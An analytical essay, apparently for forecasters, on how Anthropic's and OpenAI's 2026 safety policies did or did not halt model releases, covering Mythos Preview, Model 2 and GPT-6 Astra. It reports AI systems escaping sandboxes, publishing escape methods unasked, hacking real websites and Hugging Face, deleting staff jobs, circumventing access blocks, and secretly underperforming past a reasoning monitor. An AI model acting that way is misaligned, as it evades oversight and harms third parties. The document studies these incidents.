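The July wording made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose the fastest pace of progress before AI helped with research was 1.0, and the current pace is 1.3 but would have slowed to 0.6 without AI. Progress is then more than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April comparison, but only 1.3 times as fast as the earlier record, which fails the July one. Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development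 of better AI systems. If AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the pace might stay the same.

That is a defensible definition of a runaway process. However, a company whose progress would halve without its AI systems depends on them heavily, and that dependence could make sabotage by them more dangerous even if progress is not accelerating. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, and the appendix does not let that threshold trigger a delay.

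The other revisions were less important for releases. In late April, Anthropic gave the Trust its new powers over reviews. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm in that threshold from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the threshold changes since the previous report. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December.

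### Reaching the threshold in November

Anthropic's wording of the threshold soon mattered because its measurements came very close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, thought that progress had already passed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

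Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its changing position appeared in its prospectus. In the prospectus amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the threshold and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Eight days later, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress.

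Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's plans for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of Risk Reports, but did not in itself oblige the company to stop anything. A commitment to delay would depend on Anthropic's view of its rivals, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy.

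On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to training rather than to a release. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. According to Mathur, Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies should slow down. He presented Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he hoped for, not as requirements of the appendix.

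The delay fits Anthropic's April statement that it might hold back in situations its scenarios don't cover, but it is not a halt to releases, and outsiders cannot check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see the day it begins, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. The author still accepted that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

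### How far ahead a revisable rule can predict

Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times in total, and five of those revisions came within about six weeks of the previous version. Most revisions didn't change the conditions for stopping a release, so the number of revisions makes those conditions look less stable than they were. But a forecaster looking a year ahead still has to consider whether the relevant clause will remain in the policy.

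If a clause has a 4% chance each month of being rewritten so that it no longer binds the company, it has a 61% chance of lasting a year and a 38% chance of lasting two. Suppose that a clause still in place when a model reaches the threshold would lead to a stop half the time. The chance of a stop is then about 31% if a model reaches the threshold after one year and 19% if it does so after two.

A forecaster who assumes a constant monthly chance of a rewrite probably overestimates the chance that the clause will still be in force when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and in November it raised the possibility of another rewrite just as it expected to meet its research threshold. A company has a strong reason to revise a condition that is about to become expensive, but little reason to do so years before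 the condition applies. The chance of a rewrite therefore rises as a model approaches the threshold.

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without warning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect, so it can announce a new condition and start relying on it the same day.

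## Claude Mythos Preview and Model 2: models withheld without the rule requiring it, 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave only selected organisations access, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. In August the company disclosed a second unreleased model, Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily.

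### What Mythos Preview could do

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

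In the system card's more formal tests, Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. The larger difference was in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Opus 4.6 had written working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test based on the same flaws, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did so reliably and could exploit four separate bugs. That test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would also have to beat.

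Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These tests suggest that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but not that it could break into any system. The flaws in operating systems and browsers were a stronger reason to restrict access, because one flaw can expose every machine that runs the software.

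### Who received it

Eleven organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

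Anthropic monitored the partners' use for misuse but did not block their requests, because defenders need to do much of what a filter would stop. For a general release of a model with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block clearly prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and, in most cases, riskier dual-use work, such as developing exploits.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Withholding a model until safeguards are ready follows the logic of a halting condition, but Anthropic had not published one for cybersecurity, so outsiders could not have known beforehand what level of ability would stop a release or what safeguards would allow releases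 to resume.

### Why the policy did not require the restriction

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment of the four capabilities in the policy's table supports this. It considered the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low with its filters on. It thought the risk from new ones would remain low even if it released the model generally, though it had substantial uncertainty about this. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research.

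Only that last judgement could have led to a required delay, because reaching the research threshold would have made Mythos Preview "highly capable" and triggered the policy's commitments about competitors. The capabilities of Anthropic's models had recently improved faster than their earlier trend. The company attributed this to advances by human researchers, based on interviews whose details it could not publish. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic was less confident that this model fell short of the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

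Anthropic also acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met the policy's threshold at the time, which was giving "significant help" to people developing new weapons. It said it had meant something more demanding and would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. Even the literal reading would not have stopped the release, because Anthropic's plan for that threshold did not include withholding a model.

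The policy has no row for cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not explain the omission there. The most likely reason is that cyberattacks could do enormous damage without reaching the scale of the policy's main concerns, which are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic also chose to focus its February Risk Report on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. In a separate framework for complying with regulations, Anthropic uses a much lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

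thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he understood the argument that cyber risk was not catastrophic enough by itself, but found it odd to exclude. OpenAI includes it. Anthropic itself estimated that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year, so a model that made it much worse could plausibly do the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

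This gap predates the February rewrite. The previous policy's thresholds covered weapons and AI research, so its pause commitment would not have applied to the model's hacking skills either.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* gave two interpretations of the footnote. The policy might have failed to control the release, or the danger might have been of a kind the policy did not cover. The policy was wrong as a forecast under either interpretation, because it permitted a general release with weapons filters and Anthropic restricted the release instead.

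Only five days before the announcement, Anthropic said that it might pause even where the policy did not require it, but it did not mention cybersecurity. A leaked draft gave a better warning. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a blog post describing serious new cybersecurity risks from Mythos.

### How the stop ended

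In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer and more capable model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 and offered that configuration only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic and outside testers tried to defeat Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and from these attempts Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

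General users waited between eight and twelve weeks after the April announcement for a model that was comparable to Mythos Preview for most purposes. They still did not get its advanced hacking abilities, which had led Anthropic to withhold it. In October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions, including Mythos 5.1.

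Mythos Preview never had a general release, but the public got a model of that class by the end of June. So a forecast needs to specify whether it predicts the release of a particular model or of any model in its class.

### Costs, commerce and misbehaviour

Anthropic may also have restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone. After the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). $100 million would therefore buy at most 800 billion tokens of output. That is a lot for about 50 organisations, but split among ten million users it would be 80,000 tokens each, about the length of a short novel. Anthropic could clearly run the model on some scale, but this does not show that it could have met public demand in April.

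The restriction also had commercial advantages. It brought Anthropic publicity and gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to the model. It may also have made distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, harder. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and two of its launch partners, Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves.

The June release is the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so computing costs don't explain why the public got one and trusted partners the other. They differed in their safeguards, as would be expected if Anthropic's stated reason were true. The leaked draft also shows that Anthropic was concerned about cybersecurity before it announced the restriction, although a company might stress a model's dangers in a draft blog post partly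 to advertise its power. Costs may still have affected the timing in April, but cyber risk explains more of what Anthropic did.

The model's own behaviour is a less likely reason for withholding it. When a tester told an early version to escape from a sandbox and contact a researcher, it did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* links this escape to the decision to withhold the model. But Anthropic considered the final version its best-aligned model so far. It also used the model widely and gave it to dozens of outside organisations, which would be unlikely if it had withheld the model because of this behaviour.

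### Did the launch breach a reporting duty?

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably broke its own policy by reporting on the model too late. When Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, Version 3.0 of the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the model affected its latest Risk Report. The policy also required such a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

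Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, but some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. In the system card, Anthropic quoted the duty on public deployments when explaining why it was publishing an analysis, which suggests that it regarded Project Glasswing as a public deployment. The post argues that, if so, the partners' earlier access should also have counted as one.

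The post's claim about internal use is less certain. Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared. However, the 30-day period began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant additional risk, and the policy set no deadline for that decision.

One reader replied that a public deployment naturally means one that members of the public can use, and that Anthropic might have left the wording in its system card from an earlier plan for a general release. Another objected to this defence because he thought Anthropic repeatedly implied commitments and then retreated to a narrower reading. The policy does not define the term. The ordinary meaning of "public" favours Anthropic, but the system card weakens its defence.

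Anthropic revised the duty in May. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, not only with those in the last Risk Report. The policy still doesn't define public deployment or specify when Anthropic must decide whether an internal model poses significant additional risk.

Anthropic's duty was to publish, so even a clear breach of it would not have obliged the company to stop a release. But the February policy relies on publication instead of a pause, and if Anthropic can decide when the duty begins, the pressure from publication may come too late to affect a release.

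### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August. It described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's overall capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress.

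The difference was larger on a test based on problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test excluded problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so Mythos Preview's score understates its ability.

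Anthropic staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and work the models did largely by themselves. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports Anthropic's explanation that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions of models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

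On this explanation, Model 2 was not a release stop, because Anthropic had never planned a general release. If every unreleased experiment counted, all the large developers would have many stops unknown to outsiders. thezvi suggested that the model might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might be worried about its dangers or about helping competitors. These are reasonable guesses, but no published evidence shows that Anthropic changed its plans because of safety. OpenAI's decision that month to slow the release of its Astra model was clearly a stop, because OpenAI intended to sell the model.

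After a short review, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. It had taken a similar step with Mythos Preview, the first model whose alignment it checked for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. These checks can delay or limit internal deployment, but the public normally learns of them only if the company publishes them.

### The August Risk Report

The Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four risk ratings worsened but that neither rose above "low". The table compares the ratings with those in Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview.

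| Risk | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Low |
| Automated research | Low, with less confidence than before | Low, with less confidence again |

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although cyber risk was not among the report's main subjects. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its greater uncertainty. Anthropic repeated the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. thezvi was inclined to call the risk medium. He pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents,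 and that this came to light only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The weapons rating changed because Anthropic discovered a gap in its filters. From May 2025, when it first introduced ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that could have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker.

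Anthropic then used one of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that similar problems were now more likely to exist elsewhere. It corrected its February assessment from very low to low.

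The gap affects how much weight to give the Claude Opus 4 case, because from the start Anthropic lacked protections for a large group of people outside the company. A forecast that a company will find its safeguards sufficient may be right even if the safeguards are not fully in place.

A few contractors got around the restriction on Mythos Preview by exploiting a flaw that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without biology filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of model weights or customer data.

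Anthropic also reported failures in training and monitoring. It accidentally let the scoring process see the reasoning that models write before answering, in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the scorer, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour. Because of a separate bug, Anthropic trained an early version of Fable 5 to carry out bad behaviour that the model was only supposed to report, then restarted that training from an earlier point. An unmonitored agent with access to sensitive systems also deleted other staff's computing jobs.

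Despite these failures, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the risks, and it did not broadly slow development. It cited its handling of Mythos Preview as one benefit of having a company like itself at the frontier. thezvi saw some merit in the argument but noted that Anthropic could not be objective about it.

Anthropic's case for continuing without a pause depends on its safeguards working as the Risk Report describes. Its policy requires it to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures. This check is useful but covers only departures that Anthropic notices, and Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms in its February report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

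### Forecasting a stop that no condition covers

thezvi offers a different way to predict what these companies will do, which is to take their frameworks seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. Anthropic's revision of the new-weapons threshold fits the first prediction and its treatment of Mythos Preview the second.

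This approach would have done better in April than a literal reading of the policy, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because outsiders have to judge what is "obviously dangerous" with little information. It would be more testable as two questions: whether the company has described an ability as unusually dangerous, and whether it has safeguards for that ability ready for general use. For Mythos Preview, outsiders could answer the first question from the leaked draft before the launch, but they learned only at the announcement that the safeguards were not ready.

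A published cyber threshold was a poor guide to whether a company would withhold a model. OpenAI had such a threshold and released GPT-5.3-Codex in February after treating it as High in cyber capability. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without having one. The two models differed in ability, so the comparison does not show that thresholds make companies less careful. But someone who looked for stops only at companies with a relevant threshold would have missed Anthropic's decision.

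A correct forecast of the release would also have revealed little about risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned that the company would not release it. They continued to use it, and later used Model 2, under security measures not designed to stop nation-states from stealing a model's weights. Withholding a model from the public reduces the risk that a customer will misuse it, but the company can still use it to speed up its own research, and the model can still sabotage that work or be stolen.

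## GPT-6 Astra: the first model judged Critical, August to September 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI's halting condition arguably did apply to its next model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, confirmed the rating on 1 September, and released the model to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra, reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for selected users. No other case up to early December 2026 comes as close to testing a written halting condition, because OpenAI said publicly that Astra might be over the threshold and that some of the company's protections were not yet good enough.

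### A halt that lasts until the company writes a standard

A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. For all three capability areas, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

An appendix to the framework describes security practices and possible safeguards for High models but has nothing comparable for Critical ones. The halt would therefore end once OpenAI had written its own standard, which it did not have to publish or get approved by anyone outside the company. OpenAI would still need sufficient safeguards while development continued, but its own Safety Advisory Group and leadership would judge those too.

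OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year, though not necessarily to change it.

In the summer of 2026, a careful reader could have taken the clause literally and, because the standard was still unwritten, expected all work on a Critical model to stop for an unknown and perhaps long time. But OpenAI would write the standard itself, so another careful reader could have expected a short interruption.

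There are two routes to Critical in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- With the help of tools, it can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

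*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, said this threshold "sounds extremely high", but OpenAI had a model near it within 16 months.

### From warning to release in 27 days

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It began to require isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

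Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first news report, described the slower development as required by the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, but staff had yet to move a significant number of other workloads to safer systems. OpenAI also said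 it would revise the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Ten days later, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model to the general public on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

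The release itself may have been delayed by less than 27 days. OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not give the original launch date. If it had planned to launch in late August, for example, the delay was about a week. Holding back the larger training runs seems not to have affected the launch, because OpenAI described them as training for future versions of Astra.

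### Separating the threshold from the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident exposed weaknesses in the environments where OpenAI trained and tested all its advanced models, so OpenAI would have had to do much of the repair work even if Astra had been less capable.

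| What OpenAI slowed or limited | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, stopped straight after the incident | Hugging Face |
| Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Hugging Face and Astra's possible rating, in the August account; hardening its systems after Hugging Face, in the September account |
| Work on Astra that fell below the new security requirements, from 7 August | Astra's possible rating |
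| The largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The need for safer training environments and more evidence of alignment |
| Advanced cyber abilities at release | Astra's confirmed rating |

The two-week pause got the most attention, but its timing suggests that the threshold did not cause it. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, two days before OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical. Early test results might have contributed, but the halt clause could hardly have required a pause that started before the finding. According to the later account in September, the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and its purpose was to repair the training systems. OpenAI did tell reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI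 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but that remark concerned the safeguards as a whole.

The threshold more plausibly explains the narrower measures of 7 August and the restrictions at launch, though the incident probably influenced those too. The company's models had just broken into another firm's systems, so it had good reason to take a warning about the next model seriously. Without the incident, it might have applied the same clause more loosely.

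### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score is probably inflated, because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

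OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the engine much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day flaws during the test. The table gives results from four more tests. Irregular ran the last two.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's own internal systems (22 targets) | 10 | 1 |
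| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
| Long, multi-stage attacks (10 scenarios, solved at least once) | 9 | 6 |

The expert assessments are closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used software, some standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but didn't offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found several new flaws in a browser and after 29 hours had combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The specialists then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened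 operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in no more than 12 hours.

These are remarkable results, but they do not obviously meet the wording of the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems and flaws of all severity levels. The published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular's challenges were broader, with successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued that Astra was a very strong High model. (It did regard its tests as a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might reveal more.)

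So OpenAI chose the stricter rating in a debatable case. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's argument in February that companies have an incentive not to declare that they have reached a threshold with burdensome consequences. The declaration on 1 September had little downside for OpenAI, because it judged its safeguards ready in the same post. The pause on 7 August is stronger evidence, because OpenAI paused work over a finding that was only preliminary. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have kept testing for another month without announcing anything.

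### The case for releasing it

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers, that users would use Astra to attack other people's systems and that Astra would attack something on its own initiative.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreaks that each succeed independently, with an 8.5% chance against Astra and a 41% chance against Sol. At least one would work against Astra about 59% of the time and against Sol more than 99% of the time. The improvement is large, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI also used classifiers, checks across a user's conversations and stricter refusals for high-risk accounts. The comparison may slightly overstate the improvement. OpenAI noted in the system card that it had designed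 its fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, so those models' lower scores were to be expected.

To test for danger from the model itself, OpenAI drew on the July incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets outside the assigned task, to see whether they would cheat. At its highest reasoning setting and without safeguards, Sol seriously attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When an error message or access restriction blocked a task, Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

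OpenAI then added a monitor to every external use of Astra that involves tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a running task. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and said it would not bill customers for the extra cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

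The weakest part of the case is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that could read only the models' written reasoning caught Sol almost every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack one of the planted targets and told it about such a monitor. Some of the successful attacks then contained no written reasoning, but a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of these attacks.

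The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute did not have time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model could evade monitors.

OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely to misbehave, and that this matters more than its greater ability to hide misbehaviour when told to. That is reasonable if the tests of its behaviour are sound. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model might recognise a test and behave better because of it, which could make the results misleading. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warning that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

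OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately and secretly underperformed in tests. Such underperformance could hardly have led OpenAI to overrate Astra's hacking ability, but it could have affected the findings that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement and below Critical in biology. There is no sign that the model held back in those tests. Still, a halting condition depends on capability tests, and OpenAI now has less assurance that a low score means low ability.

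### Did OpenAI follow the clause?

On a strict reading, the clause applies only once a model has reached Critical, so it never required OpenAI to stop anything. On 1 September, OpenAI found both that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it never officially had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards.

That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct. It had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level, and on 7 August it wrote that it was applying the same principle to Astra. Doubt should also have been enough to treat a model as Critical, where the danger is greater. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical. The fairer comparison therefore starts on 7 August.

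| What the April 2025 text provides for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security | Stopped work on Astra that fell below its new security requirements and continued the rest | Met only if the new requirements already amounted to a Critical standard |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused workloads that lacked them | Probably met, on OpenAI's own account |
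| Sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient before the launch | Met, on OpenAI's own judgement |
| An update to the framework, which OpenAI expected to make before any model reached Critical | Announced one on 18 August and launched Astra without it | Not fulfilled, but an expectation and not a duty |
| Public information about the test results and safeguards | Published four posts and a system card by launch day | Met |

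OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Staff continued some training and testing, prepared the safeguards and got the model ready for launch. The clause has no exception for work done in secure conditions, so OpenAI complied with it only if it had already specified a Critical standard. It may have done so, because by 7 August it had some version of a set of strengthened requirements and was sorting Astra's workloads by whether they met them. If those requirements counted as the standard, the halt ended almost immediately, and the pauses that followed came from the duty to have the safeguards in place.

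Outsiders cannot confirm this. OpenAI did not publish anything it called a Critical standard, but on 18 August it described the requirements for Astra's research environments in some detail. They included separate sandboxes for model-written code and a network design in which a single breach would not give access to the internet. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI published this description 11 days after the warning and ten days before the largest run restarted, so something like a standard was public before that run resumed, but not during the work that continued between 7 and 18 August.

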